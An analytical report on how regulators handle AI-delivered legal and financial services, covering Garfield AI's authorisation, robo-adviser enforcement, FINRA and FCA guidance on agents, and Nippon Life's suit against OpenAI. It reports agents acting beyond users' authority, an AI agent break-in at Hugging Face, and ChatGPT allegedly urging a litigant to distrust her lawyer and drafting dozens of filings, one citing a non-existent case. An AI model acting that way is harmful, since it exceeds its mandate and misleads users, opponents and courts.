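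In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law Ltd, known as Garfield AI. The firm pursues small debts through the courts and delivers its whole service through AI. Conducting litigation is a reserved activity, so a software company could not have done this for clients without authorisation.

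### What the regulator checked at Garfield

Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how Garfield works. A user uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the claim is still within the legal time limit and whether the debtor looks solvent. It then drafts either a "polite chaser" for £2 or, for £7.50, a letter before action, which formally threatens a claim. If the debtor doesn't pay, the system can prepare the claim, respond to the defence and assemble the papers for trial. It handles debts of up to £10,000.

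The application took eight months. According to the SRA's news release, the main safeguards were these:

- The firm has processes for checking the quality of its work, keeping client information confidential and avoiding conflicts of interest.
- The system cannot propose case law, because language models sometimes invent it.
- The system takes a step only after the client has approved it.
- The firm supervises and monitors the system, with closer oversight during the launch.
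- Named solicitors answer for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong.
- The firm carries at least the minimum insurance that every regulated law firm needs.

The SRA did not mention an accuracy test, a pass mark or a rule that a lawyer must approve each document. The only approval it listed was the client's. Clients can check facts well but are poor at checking law. A plumber will notice if a letter states the wrong amount, but probably not if it overlooks a defence. The ban on case law prevents one kind of legal error but not others, such as misreading a contract.

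Garfield's lawyers do check documents, and most of what is publicly known about those checks comes from its co-founder Philip Young, a solicitor. At the launch, Young told the Law Gazette that he was personally checking every output, which would not be viable if the system became widely used. This is because the £7.50 price pays for only three minutes of a solicitor's time, even at a low rate of £150 an hour. Young planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results.

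*Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reported that, as of April 2026, lawyers were still checking every document that a language model had helped to write. Young said that they rarely changed anything, and that "the human-in-the-loop might be more a risk factor than a benefit". But a low rate of corrections could mean that the drafts are good or that the reviewers have stopped reading closely. The firm could find out which by planting errors in some drafts and seeing whether the reviewers catch them.

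Sampling would be a much weaker check. If a firm issues 1,000 documents a month, ten of them faulty, and a lawyer reads a random 5%, the lawyer has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one faulty document. Choosing the riskiest documents would improve the odds if the firm could identify them.

### The trial at Wandsworth

In June 2026, Garfield announced its first win at trial. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, had claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business. According to One Essex Court, the barristers' chambers that supplied her advocate, the claim depended on an oral agreement she said the parties had reached in a Kensington bar some years earlier. The parties disagreed about whether it existed and what its terms were. The business hired a solicitor and a barrister and brought a counterclaim.

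Taquidir used Garfield for all the legal work before the trial. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* lists the letter before claim, the particulars of claim, a response to the counterclaim, a questionnaire about how the court should manage the case, four witness statements and the trial bundle. Garfield then instructed Dominic Li, a barrister in his first year at his chambers, who argued the case at a three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court on 14 May. The judge later awarded the full £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* puts Garfield's fees at about £400 but does not give the barrister's fee.

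In a LinkedIn post quoted in The Independent's *AI lawyer wins UK court case in historic first* (2026), Li wrote that Garfield's documents gave him "a solid foundation" for cross-examination and closing submissions, but that "this was not a case that could be won on paper". He thought AI could now prepare a case competently at a fraction of the usual cost, but that human advocacy still won contested trials. As a barrister, he has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it fits this dispute because the judge had to decide whose account of a conversation to believe, and cross-examination tests such accounts.

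The result shows that the system, with its lawyers' checks, produced documents good enough to take a disputed claim through to judgment against professional opponents. It is very weak evidence of how often the system makes mistakes. A firm that wins 90% of its trials is less than twice as likely to win any given trial as a firm that wins 50%, so one win barely distinguishes them. Taquidir may also have won because her evidence was better. The judge's job was to decide the claim, not to assess the drafting, so accepting the papers without comment is not necessarily the "true compliment" Young takes it to be. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* notes that the judgment is unreported, so outsiders can't examine the reasoning.

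Alex Cook, a litigator whose own firm uses AI, doubts that the software did anything remarkable. Cook argues that much small-claims work follows a set process, and that templates and mail merge could achieve similar results. That is a fair description of a chaser letter, but it fits less well with four witness statements about a disputed conversation. A language model drafting those statements might also fill a gap in a witness's memory with something plausible. Solicitors must not influence the substance of evidence, and only the witness knows whether the draft matches what she remembers, so the client's approval matters more here than a lawyer's.

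Garfield says that users started more than 600 claims in just over a year and that it recovered or resolved more than £500,000 for them, or roughly £830 per claim started. These totals don't show how many debtors paid after the first letter, or how many claimants lost or gave up. A debtor may pay because a formal demand has arrived, regardless of how well it is drafted. Users also started only two or three claims per working day, few enough for lawyers to check the documents, so Garfield's record is evidence about the software and its reviewers together.

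Young says that Taquidir could not have afforded lawyers and that there would have been no case without Garfield. People in her position would otherwise have to write off the debt or sue without help. Garfield can therefore be useful to them without being as good as a solicitor, provided it doesn't lead them to bring claims they are likely to lose.

### Later AI-based firms

LawFairy, which the SRA authorised in February 2026, tries to avoid routine checking. Its program encodes UK immigration law as decision paths, so the same facts always produce the same answer. Generative AI supports the interface but doesn't determine the legal conclusions. In Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, the founder, Raj Panasar, says that thousands of tests, some by immigration lawyers, make ongoing supervision unnecessary.

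A perfectly consistent program can still apply the wrong rule. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, told Thomas that such a system may fail to recognise that a case falls under an exception or calls for discretion. LawFairy flags questions of exception or discretion for human input and refers clients who want advice to outside solicitors. Lund also questioned whether complaints procedures are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement.

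LawFairy's first completed consumer case involved both software and a solicitor. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes a Swiss national whose immigration adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. LawFairy's £149 assessment identified the right one. A solicitor then found further unresolved issues and took the corrected application through to approval. One case is too little to establish accuracy, but it shows that the human advisers clients would otherwise use also make mistakes.

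Conclusive Legal, a litigation firm that launched in November 2026 with SRA approval, has a solicitor check everything. Its founder said that its system found all but one of 152 issues planted in a document, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026). A test on one document is weak evidence of how the system handles others, and the figure doesn't include false alarms. Conclusive's letters before action start at £795, more than a hundred times Garfield's price. The comparison is rough, because Conclusive takes larger cases and includes a half-hour call, but much of the difference probably pays for solicitors' time.

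Checking can also depend on what the software flags. Chambers' *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* describes a firm called Covenant, whose AI system checks each document against about 150 questions. When the system flags an issue, lawyers can open the document and assess it. This saves a lot of reading, but a lawyer who opens only flagged documents will not find problems the system missed in the others.

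### Arizona and the ownership of law firms

Most US states forbid people who aren't lawyers to own any part of a law firm or share in its fees. Garfield has a quantum physicist as co-founder and has raised money from angel investors, so it would probably have to reorganise before it could operate as a law firm in those states. The ban is meant to keep investors from putting profit ahead of clients, but it also prevents technology companies from easily supplying legal services directly, however good their software is.

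Arizona's Supreme Court abolished the state's ban on non-lawyers owning law firms with effect from January 2021. Non-lawyers may now own a firm that is licensed as an "alternative business structure", a term that England already used for law firms with non-lawyer owners. The firm must appoint a compliance lawyer, and its lawyers keep their usual professional duties. Eudia, a company that sells AI tools to corporate legal departments, opened a law firm called Eudia Counsel under these rules in September 2025.

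Arizona's reform changes who may own and finance a law firm, but still allows only licensed people to practise law. An AI company can employ lawyers and sell their services alongside its software, but the licence does not permit the software to practise on its own. Utah has gone further by relaxing some practice rules in a legal sandbox. Thomas reported in April 2026 that no other jurisdiction had yet followed the SRA in authorising AI-enabled firms.

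Ownership rules can still influence where such firms set up. Lina, a company whose AI agents prepare legal work for lawyers in Belgium and France, plans to apply for an English alternative business structure (ABS) licence in 2027. Hilborne (2026) reports in *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS* that Lina's co-founder considers it "much easier" to turn a technology company into a law firm in England and Wales than in Belgium.

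### Whether authorisation says anything about the software

When a conventional law firm applies for authorisation, its solicitors have already passed their exams and hold their own licences, so the regulator can normally concentrate on management, money and insurance. Garfield's solicitors have qualified too, but they don't write most of the documents. Their qualifications are evidence that they can recognise a bad draft, but how much that protects clients depends on how many drafts they read and how carefully.

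Accounts differ on how closely the SRA examined the system itself. Young says it looked at "the product, the people involved and the risks". The Law Society of Scotland's *Authorising the algorithm* interprets the decision as approval of a system built "not around lawyers but around law itself". But an SRA spokesperson told Thomas that LawFairy "was authorised in the same way we authorise any law firm we regulate". The SRA may have examined both products closely, but its public statement on Garfield contains no measure of accuracy that a client could compare with another firm's.

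The main reply to this objection is that a regulator can control how a firm uses software without scoring the software. The Court of Appeal's ruling in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026) suggests how. The court considered what it means to "carry on the conduct of litigation" when unauthorised people do some of the work. According to the SRA's summary, the authorised individual remains responsible for delegated tasks and is therefore the person conducting the litigation. The same reasoning would probably apply to tasks that a solicitor delegates to software, although the case concerned human staff rather than AI.

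A solicitor who is named as responsible for work must also supervise it effectively. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* gives examples from the revised guidance. Solicitors may supervise through structured workflows, provided that unusual issues are referred to them and they track the progress of cases. A solicitor with their own caseload who reviews the work of ten paralegals only every few months is not supervising effectively. A firm like Garfield could meet this standard without a lawyer reading every letter, but only if its system can recognise which cases are unusual. The regulator therefore can't entirely avoid the question of whether the software is competent.

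The SRA can also punish firms and solicitors. *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice prompted partly by false citations in court documents, tells solicitors that they remain accountable for their work however they prepared it. Firms must have effective controls, and someone with at least three years' experience as a lawyer must supervise their regulated work. Those who disregard the notice risk disciplinary action, so the people who decide how the firm uses AI could lose their livelihoods.

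But enforcement depends on somebody noticing the problem. The SRA received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the New Law Journal. Some came from senior judges and others from solicitors reporting themselves. A weak argument in a £900 debt claim is much harder to spot than a false citation, which can be looked up. It is harder still if neither party has a lawyer, and the claimant may conclude that the case was bad.

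In serious cases, the SRA can intervene in a firm, which means taking control of its files and client money. It did this to the PM Law Group in February 2026. The SRA's *Latest news releases and statements* records that the regulator later published an outside law firm's review of how it had handled events before the intervention. Intervention protects future clients, but clients whose cases have already failed still need compensation.

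Better information would make these powers more useful. Young says that Garfield has real-time analytics and can track the quality of its results mathematically. The SRA could require regular reports, as Utah does with Doctronic. These could cover how often lawyers correct a draft, how serious the errors are and how many claims fail because of them. The SRA could then make any move from full checking to sampling depend on those figures. The evidence would come from real clients' cases, and the SRA would not need to design an exam.

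These powers apply only to firms that need authorisation. Rose (2026) reports in *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"* that Kyra Law, which uses AI for routine commercial work such as start-up fundraising, gained more than 150 clients in its first six months and is not currently regulated. English law allows Kyra to operate unregulated because it can avoid the short list of reserved activities. Kyra says that a qualified solicitor approves everything that leaves the firm, and those solicitors still answer to the SRA as individuals. But the SRA can't require the firm itself to carry insurance or report its errors, and the firm has no authorisation for the SRA to withdraw.

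## Authorising the firm: financial advice and dealing

Finance had automated advisers long before law had Garfield, and its regulators also chose to authorise the firm and leave the software to it. Financial regulation has the same weakness that Kyra Law exposes in legal regulation, but on a much larger scale. A general-purpose chatbot can discuss savings, pensions and debts with millions of people even though its maker holds no financial authorisation.

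### Robo-advisers in the United States

A robo-adviser is an online service that uses an algorithm to build and manage an investment portfolio. The customer answers questions about age, income, goals and tolerance for losses. The software then chooses a mix of funds, buys them and rebalances when the mix drifts. The company behind it registers as an investment adviser, often with the SEC, and owes its clients the same fiduciary duty as a firm of human advisers. Most human advisers take a qualifying exam, but there is no equivalent for the algorithm, and the SEC does not test it before customers use it.

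In February 2017, SEC staff issued guidance on how robo-advisers could meet their duties. Under the guidance, firms should tell clients that an algorithm manages the account, what the algorithm assumes and when a human might override it. Firms should use a client questionnaire that gathers enough information to support suitable advice, and should check for contradictory answers, such as those of a client who cannot afford losses but asks for an aggressive portfolio. They should also test their code before using it and monitor it afterwards. The guidance left the choice of tests to the firms and set no pass mark.

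The SEC has taken action against such firms for failing their clients. Betterment agreed in 2023 to pay $9 million over its automated tax-saving service. According to the SEC, Betterment had not told clients that the software was checking their accounts less often, and coding errors stopped it from working for some of them. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits. In 2022, three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million over a robo-adviser that kept part of each portfolio in cash. The SEC found that Schwab's own data showed the cash would lower clients' returns under most market conditions, while Schwab earned money by lending it out.

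A technical test might have found Betterment's coding errors, but probably not the problem at Schwab, where the software held as much cash as the company intended and the fault was the company's conflict of interest. A fiduciary duty covers both failures, but the SEC acted several years after each began.

Later SEC changes have left this approach in place without adding an exam for algorithms. In 2024, the SEC tightened its registration conditions for internet-only advisers, who must now advise all their clients through a working interactive website. In 2025, it withdrew a proposal that would have required firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in their predictive software.

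The record of robo-advisers is only a rough guide to newer systems. A typical robo-adviser chooses from a short list of funds according to fixed rules, so the firm can check what it recommends for every combination of customer answers. Nobody can check every case for a language model that accepts any question.

### What FINRA expects of brokerage firms

FINRA regulates brokerage firms, which carry out trades for customers. In *GenAI*, a chapter of its annual oversight report for 2026, FINRA warns that AI agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority" and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace afterwards. It also warns that a general-purpose agent may lack the industry knowledge for complex tasks, and that training an agent with a badly designed reward could lead it to make decisions that harm investors.

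In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which FINRA published in January 2026, Ruppert describes six types of agent that firms are beginning to explore. Some analyse the market, devise a trading strategy and execute it. Ruppert adds that agents lack human employees' tacit knowledge and may be less predictable than traditional supervision assumes.

Suppose a customer tells a broker's AI agent to sell enough shares to raise $10,000. The agent sells shares that have tripled in value, which creates a large tax bill, although other holdings would have raised the same amount with almost no tax. The firm could not explain that choice from the trade confirmation alone. To judge whether the agent followed its instructions, the firm needs to know what the customer wrote, which account data the agent read and which version of the model was running. FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which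 model version they used and when, track agents' actions and have people check the results.

The observations are suggestions for meeting existing duties, and Ruppert states that they create no new requirements. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. Firms therefore choose their own controls, and FINRA can later decide that those controls were inadequate. An AI agent thus works under a firm's supervision, as a human representative does, but without first passing an exam.

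Supervision is harder when the agent belongs to the customer. Mills reports that the US platforms Robinhood and Public let customers connect their own agents to trade according to set criteria. The broker can limit what a connected agent does in the account, but it did not choose the model and may never see the reasoning behind an order. FINRA's suggestions mainly concern AI that firms deploy themselves.

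### How many people want financial help from AI

The most detailed official study of these questions is the review that Mills led for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in the UK. It appeared on 6 July 2026 with seven recommendations. Mills found the existing framework sound, and firms mostly asked for clearer guidance on how it applies. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) says there will be no separate rulebook for AI.

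Part of the case for AI financial advice is the "advice gap". Only about 9% of UK adults receive regulated financial advice in a year, and 61% of adults with at least £10,000 to invest hold three-quarters or more of it in cash. Not all of them need an adviser, since cash is sensible for someone about to buy a house. But an adviser's fee can easily exceed the benefit for someone with modest savings, so cheap automated help could reach people whom human advisers do not serve.

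Mills commissioned an online survey of 5,026 UK bank customers in April 2026. Among those who had done at least one financial task, 16% used AI to help. The share was 20% for reviewing investments and 17% for managing debt, but only 7% for bills and subscriptions. People therefore use AI most often for decisions where a mistake can be expensive.

Interest fell as the software did more by itself. When the survey described three imaginary services, 36% of respondents said they would probably or definitely use AI that made recommendations, 30% would use AI that asked permission before each action, and 20% would use AI that acted alone within preset goals. Respondents had not tried these products, so their answers are weak evidence of what people would do with their own money. Another 24% said nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services.

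Respondents who might be persuaded most often wanted clear protection if something went wrong (32%) and evidence of accuracy (30%). Yet only 40% knew they would have no formal recourse after taking financial advice from a general-purpose AI service. The rest believed some protection existed or did not know.

### Chatbots outside the perimeter

The regulatory perimeter is the line between activities that need a regulator's permission and those that do not. In Britain, the Treasury sets it by listing activities and products, and the FCA can recommend changes. A firm needs authorisation if it carries on a listed activity "by way of business", whether it uses people or software. Mills describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on the customer's circumstances, and guidance as information that does not amount to one.

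The FCA says that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. Fatchett (2026), a solicitor, disputes the first point in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, writing that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". The law gives this doubt some support. For an unauthorised company, the definition of investment advice is wider than a personal recommendation and can include a view on the merits of buying a particular investment. A chatbot that tells a user to buy a named fund comes close to meeting that definition. It is less clear whether a company selling a tool that will discuss almost anything is giving investment advice "by way of business".

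Authorised firms can also offer "targeted support", which lets them make a suggestion designed for a group of customers who share characteristics. The table compares it with the alternatives.

| Source of help | Who answers for it | How personal it can be | What the customer can do after bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated advice, from a person or software | Authorised firm | Fully personal | Complain to the firm, then to the ombudsman; claim compensation if the firm has failed |
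| Targeted support | Authorised firm | Designed for a group of similar customers | The same |
| General-purpose chatbot | A company that needs no financial authorisation, in the FCA's view | As personal as the information the user supplies | Complain to the company or go to court |

The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between customers and firms without charging the customer. If an authorised firm collapses, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme can pay for losses from bad investment advice, up to a limit. American compensation funds do not cover bad advice, so an investor who switches from an authorised adviser to a chatbot loses more protection in Britain than in the United States.

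Mills's first recommendation is that the FCA consider a review of general-purpose AI outside the perimeter, to finish within three to six months, or by early January 2027. The review would examine how people use these tools for savings, pensions, mortgages and debts, what harm results and how the "by way of business" test applies. The FCA could then amend its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter or leave things as they are. Some summaries overstate this recommendation. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) says the FCA "will" review the perimeter, but Mills could only advise it to consider a review.

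Mills suggests that the FCA consider asking for stronger powers in the longer term. One route is the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can subject a particular activity to rules without requiring full authorisation. Mills also suggests giving the FCA direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which the competition authority currently enforces.

### Named managers and untested models

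Inside the perimeter, the FCA relies heavily on personal accountability. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a named executive is responsible for each important part of a firm's business. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the FCA can act against the executive for failing to take "reasonable steps" to prevent it. Mills notes that this could restrain a firm that would otherwise budget for fines as a cost of rapid growth, because its executives would find it harder to accept the end of their careers.

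The third recommendation concerns executives' accountability as software takes over more decisions. Mills considers the regime robust while AI informs or recommends and a human decides, but under strain when the human only approves actions or watches the results. Suppose a bank's savings assistant runs on another company's model. The supplier updates the model, and the assistant begins to overlook withdrawal penalties. The executive is still accountable but may not know that anything has changed. Reasonable steps might then include repeating the tests after each update, setting alarms for unusual recommendations and being able to switch the assistant off. Mills wants the FCA to clarify what steps it expects, although no firm argued for a different model of accountability.

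The Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, is similarly difficult to apply when an agent makes thousands of small decisions over a year. A customer can understand and accept one recommendation, but consent given at the start is little evidence that they understood all the decisions that followed, and losses may build up before anyone notices.

Mills also recommends that the FCA strengthen its own ability to assess AI models, because firms' and suppliers' assessments may not be enough. The FCA's AI Lab, which helps firms test AI, would study current models but concentrate on new designs, and would publish what it learned. But Mills says it should do this "without becoming a certification function". The FCA might therefore know that one model handles pension questions much worse than another without passing or failing either.

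A good argument for this restraint is that if the FCA certified a model, a bank that deployed it badly could cite the certificate as evidence of reasonable steps, which would shift part of the responsibility from the bank to the regulator. But without certification, customers and small firms, which cannot test models well themselves, would have no official results to compare. The FCA could help them by publishing error rates for common tasks while leaving firms fully responsible for the systems they choose.

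### Minimum conditions for agents

Mills's fifth recommendation comes closest to a licence for AI representatives. The FCA would consider minimum conditions for any agent that acts for a consumer in financial services. The agent would need valid instructions, a link to an identity and a mandate that others can verify, including its scope, its limits and how the customer can revoke it. Firms would also have to be able to show how their agents behave in live use and intervene when an agent exceeds its limits.

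Mills sets out four ways to build such a framework:

1. **A protocol for finance.** Firms would follow a common "trusted agent protocol" when they build agents.
2. **Standards within Open Finance.** Open Finance is a plan to let customers share their data across savings, investments, pensions and other products. An industry committee would add standards for agents that use the data.
3. **International principles.** The FCA would work with standard-setting bodies abroad, perhaps alongside work at home.
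4. **A protocol for the whole economy.** Several regulators would build one system for finance and other sectors.

Mills recommends using Open Finance because work on it has begun and the standards could spread across many financial markets. The main drawback is that agents may be managing people's savings before Open Finance is ready. Mills says a separate protocol could be introduced before Open Finance or alongside it. An economy-wide version might bring the largest benefits but may exceed the FCA's powers and capacity. Payment companies are already building similar checks for purchases.

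These conditions are mostly about authority. If a saver let an agent move up to £500 a month into any instant-access account until June, a bank could check the identity, the amount, the type of account and the date. It could not tell from the mandate whether the saver should have paid off a credit card instead. Mills makes a related point about the data an agent has on what its user wants. If that data is wrong, the agent may competently pursue the wrong goal while keeping every transfer within its limits.

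### What the FCA has done since July

The FCA gave its main response in October. *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), a speech by the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, covered both chatbots and agents. The FCA is incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), which does not identify the seventh or mention the start of a perimeter review.

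Rusu asked the makers of general-purpose AI for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when their systems produce financial information or advice. The FCA also published examples of AI practice at financial firms, which add no new requirements. It confirmed that firms remain responsible for AI they get from other suppliers. It plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability. Rusu wants major incident reports to cover significant AI failures and near misses. The FCA set no deadline for the framework or the disclaimers.

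Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out pressing for new legislation despite the risks. The FCA could still hold a review or issue new guidance, which Mills says can provide clarity without legislation, but its position is in tension with Mills's proposal to seek new powers.

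### The argument over extending the perimeter

Someone with £6,000 in savings and a £6,000 credit-card debt at 24% interest might ask a chatbot how to make the savings grow. If it suggests a share fund without asking about debts, and the fund returns 6%, they gain £360 in a year but pay about £1,440 in interest, leaving them £1,080 worse off than if they had cleared the card. If an authorised adviser had made the same mistake, the saver could have complained to the ombudsman. A chatbot user can try to claim under consumer law or for negligence, but few people would go to court over £1,080.

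Supporters of a wider perimeter argue that the risk to this person is the same whoever gives the advice. Many users do not know that the protection differs. EconoTimes reports a July 2026 FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that regulation covered financial information from AI. A disclaimer might correct that belief, but it would not give users anyone to complain to.

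Another argument concerns fair competition. Regulated firms told Mills that they are not allowed to offer support as personal as a chatbot's, so companies that accept legal duties have to give vaguer answers than those that do not. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Maria Fritzsche of the wealth-management trade body PIMFA calls for "a level playing field for regulated firms". Established firms gain from rules that burden their rivals, so their support is weak evidence by itself. Their complaint matters more if chatbot makers start to earn money from referrals or paid placement, which Mills expects could happen before oversight adapts. A chatbot could then favour funds that pay its maker, as an adviser on commission might, but without an adviser's duties.

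One argument against extension is that it could reduce the help available to the 91% of adults who receive no regulated advice in a given year. For many of them, the alternative to a chatbot is a web search or nothing. If every personal answer about money required authorisation, AI companies might make their systems refuse such questions, and people with small savings would lose the most. Greg Davies of the consultancy Oxford Risk argues in International Adviser that giving everyone "a plausible-sounding chatbot" will not close the advice gap, because AI improves outcomes only if it is built around a genuine understanding of the client. But a chatbot only needs to be better than what its users would otherwise do, and it probably is for simple tasks such as explaining compound interest.

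There is also little evidence of harm so far. Debt advisers told Mills about clients who had received wrong information from chatbots and were hard to guide back to safer choices. They did not measure how often this happens or what it costs. Enforcement would be another problem. The FCA could act against a large company that sells a chatbot in Britain, but a model that people download and run on their own computers may have no provider to authorise.

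Explaining what a pension is carries little risk, so requiring authorisation for it would add cost for little benefit. The case for regulation is much stronger when a chatbot's maker takes money from the sellers of products the chatbot recommends, or when the chatbot can move the user's money. Rules under the Designated Activities Regime could cover those two activities alone, such as a duty to disclose payments and to ask about debts before suggesting an investment. But the government would have to bring the activities into the regime, and the FCA has said it will not lobby for new laws.

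China has gone further in regulating the software itself. Mills's international comparison describes a government registration process for new AI systems there. Under financial regulators' rules from 2018, firms that use AI to give investment advice must also hold an investment adviser's qualification. Institutions that manage assets with AI must file the model's main parameters and the logic of its investment choices with the regulator, and must step in if flaws in the model cause herd behaviour that threatens the market. These filings give officials more information about an automated adviser than the SEC's registration forms do. But filing does not test the model, and officials can learn much less from the parameters of a large language model than from those of the simple portfolio algorithms of 2018.

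## Reserving the work for licensed humans

Some lawyers and legislators would let only licensed humans give the public personal advice, however well software scored in tests. Those humans could still use AI for research and drafting. In much of the United States, this is arguably the law already, because unauthorised-practice rules seldom make an exception for software. Courts have not settled whether these rules apply to software.

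### Why a human should answer for the advice

The argument for reserving legal work for licensed lawyers dates back to at least 1841. That year, in *Robb v. Smith*, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a document that an unlicensed agent had signed for a client, and said the licensing rule protected clients from the mistakes of "pretenders". Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts the case but notes that many states in that period let almost anyone practise law. In 1842, New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21.

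Lewis Kaplan, a federal judge in New York, made the modern case for licensing more fully in a March 2026 ruling on whether trained volunteers without law licences could advise people facing debt-collection lawsuits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reprints much of the opinion. Kaplan was concerned that an unlicensed adviser might be incompetent, carry on despite a conflict of interest, or advise a client to mislead the court. He thought these risks were close to their greatest when somebody advises a particular person about a pending lawsuit.

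A benchmark can measure incompetence, but the other two risks depend on what the adviser stands to gain or lose. A lawyer who lies to a judge or exploits a client's secrets can lose a career and the respect of colleagues, and the client can sue. The threat of punishment also gives lawyers a reason to turn down a paying client's hopeless claim. In US federal courts, whoever signs a document vouches that it is not frivolous and has no improper purpose, and the judge can punish a lawyer who signs one that fails either test. Turning down such a claim protects the opponent and the court as well as the client. Software has no career to lose, and its maker may earn more by keeping users engaged than by disappointing them.

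This argument is strong against a chatbot that no licensed person is responsible for, but weaker against a firm like Garfield AI, where named solicitors are responsible for the output. It also assumes that the client can get a lawyer, since a lawyer's duty of loyalty doesn't help people who can't afford one.

### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

The insurer Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March. According to its complaint, Graciela Dela Torre had sued Nippon Life over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up all related claims. A year later, her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case. Nippon Life alleges that she gave his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT answered yes. She then dismissed her lawyers and represented herself in court, using ChatGPT to draft her documents.

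The judge refused to reopen the case about three weeks after she asked, but she kept filing. The complaint lists nearly 90 motions, notices and other documents across two lawsuits, including one that cited a non-existent case. Nippon Life puts its costs at about $300,000, or more than $3,000 per document, while a chatbot can draft such documents for almost nothing. The company wants OpenAI to pay that sum plus $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. If the allegations are true, they support the argument about refusal, because few lawyers would have risked signing those documents.

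OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit on 15 May. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill, as RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports. It also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and use a tool, and that the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were appropriate.

The first argument looks weak, because the defendant, OpenAI, is a legal person. Nippon Life argues in its reply brief, which Kalish describes, that a company is responsible for its tools. The second argument is better, because a publisher of legal forms doesn't practise law when a reader files too many of them. But ChatGPT allegedly assessed a particular letter from a lawyer, which a book of forms cannot do.

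If OpenAI won on the ground that only a human can practise law, people harmed by a chatbot's advice would have nobody to pursue under the licensing statute. Mixon (2026), in *The practice nobody licensed*, warns that if no one is responsible when AI practises law, "we might be abolishing our profession". OpenAI could also win on a narrower ground, because Nippon Life relied on a nineteenth-century Illinois statute about unlicensed persons. Kalish thinks a 1917 statute that bans corporations from providing legal services is the obvious fit, but Nippon Life did not plead it. A defeat for Nippon Life might therefore leave open whether chatbots break Illinois law.

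Nippon Life also accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement and of helping her abuse the court process. These claims depend largely on what OpenAI knew and intended. In its complaint, Nippon Life says that Dela Torre told ChatGPT about the settlement, and it attributes that knowledge to OpenAI. OpenAI replies that a language model cannot have the necessary knowledge or intent. Nippon Life has since cited OpenAI's own description of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as "hyperfocused" on a goal. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

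Courts have narrower ways to deal with too many filings. A federal judge can fine a litigant or require them to get permission before filing again, which leaves the chatbot available to people who use it sensibly. However, the judge usually acts only after the opponent has paid to respond, and a fine has little effect on someone without money. Courts may need these measures more often, since Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in over 18% of documents from people without lawyers.

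### New York's Senate Bill S7263

The Illinois court has to apply a statute about people to a chatbot. New York's Senate Bill S7263, which Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced in April 2025, would create a rule specifically for chatbots, but it has not become law. The original bill would have stopped chatbots from giving professional advice, while the version amended in May 2026 would stop them from posing as professionals. Both versions cover law, medicine, nursing, engineering and several other professions, but not financial advising.

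The table compares the New York State Senate's original text, *New York Senate Bill S07263* (2025), with its amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025).

| | Original, April 2025 | Amended, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | Letting a chatbot give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a human gave it | Knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be unlawful for a human |
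| Who is liable | The "proprietor", meaning whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, including government bodies | The "operator", meaning a person or business that does the same, including some affiliates and owners |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Compulsory, but no defence | Compulsory, but no defence |
| Users who deliberately get round safeguards | No exception | Operator not liable for the resulting impersonation |
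| Enforcement | Private suits for actual damages, plus legal costs if the violation was wilful | Suits by the state attorney general for an injunction and up to $15,000 a day |

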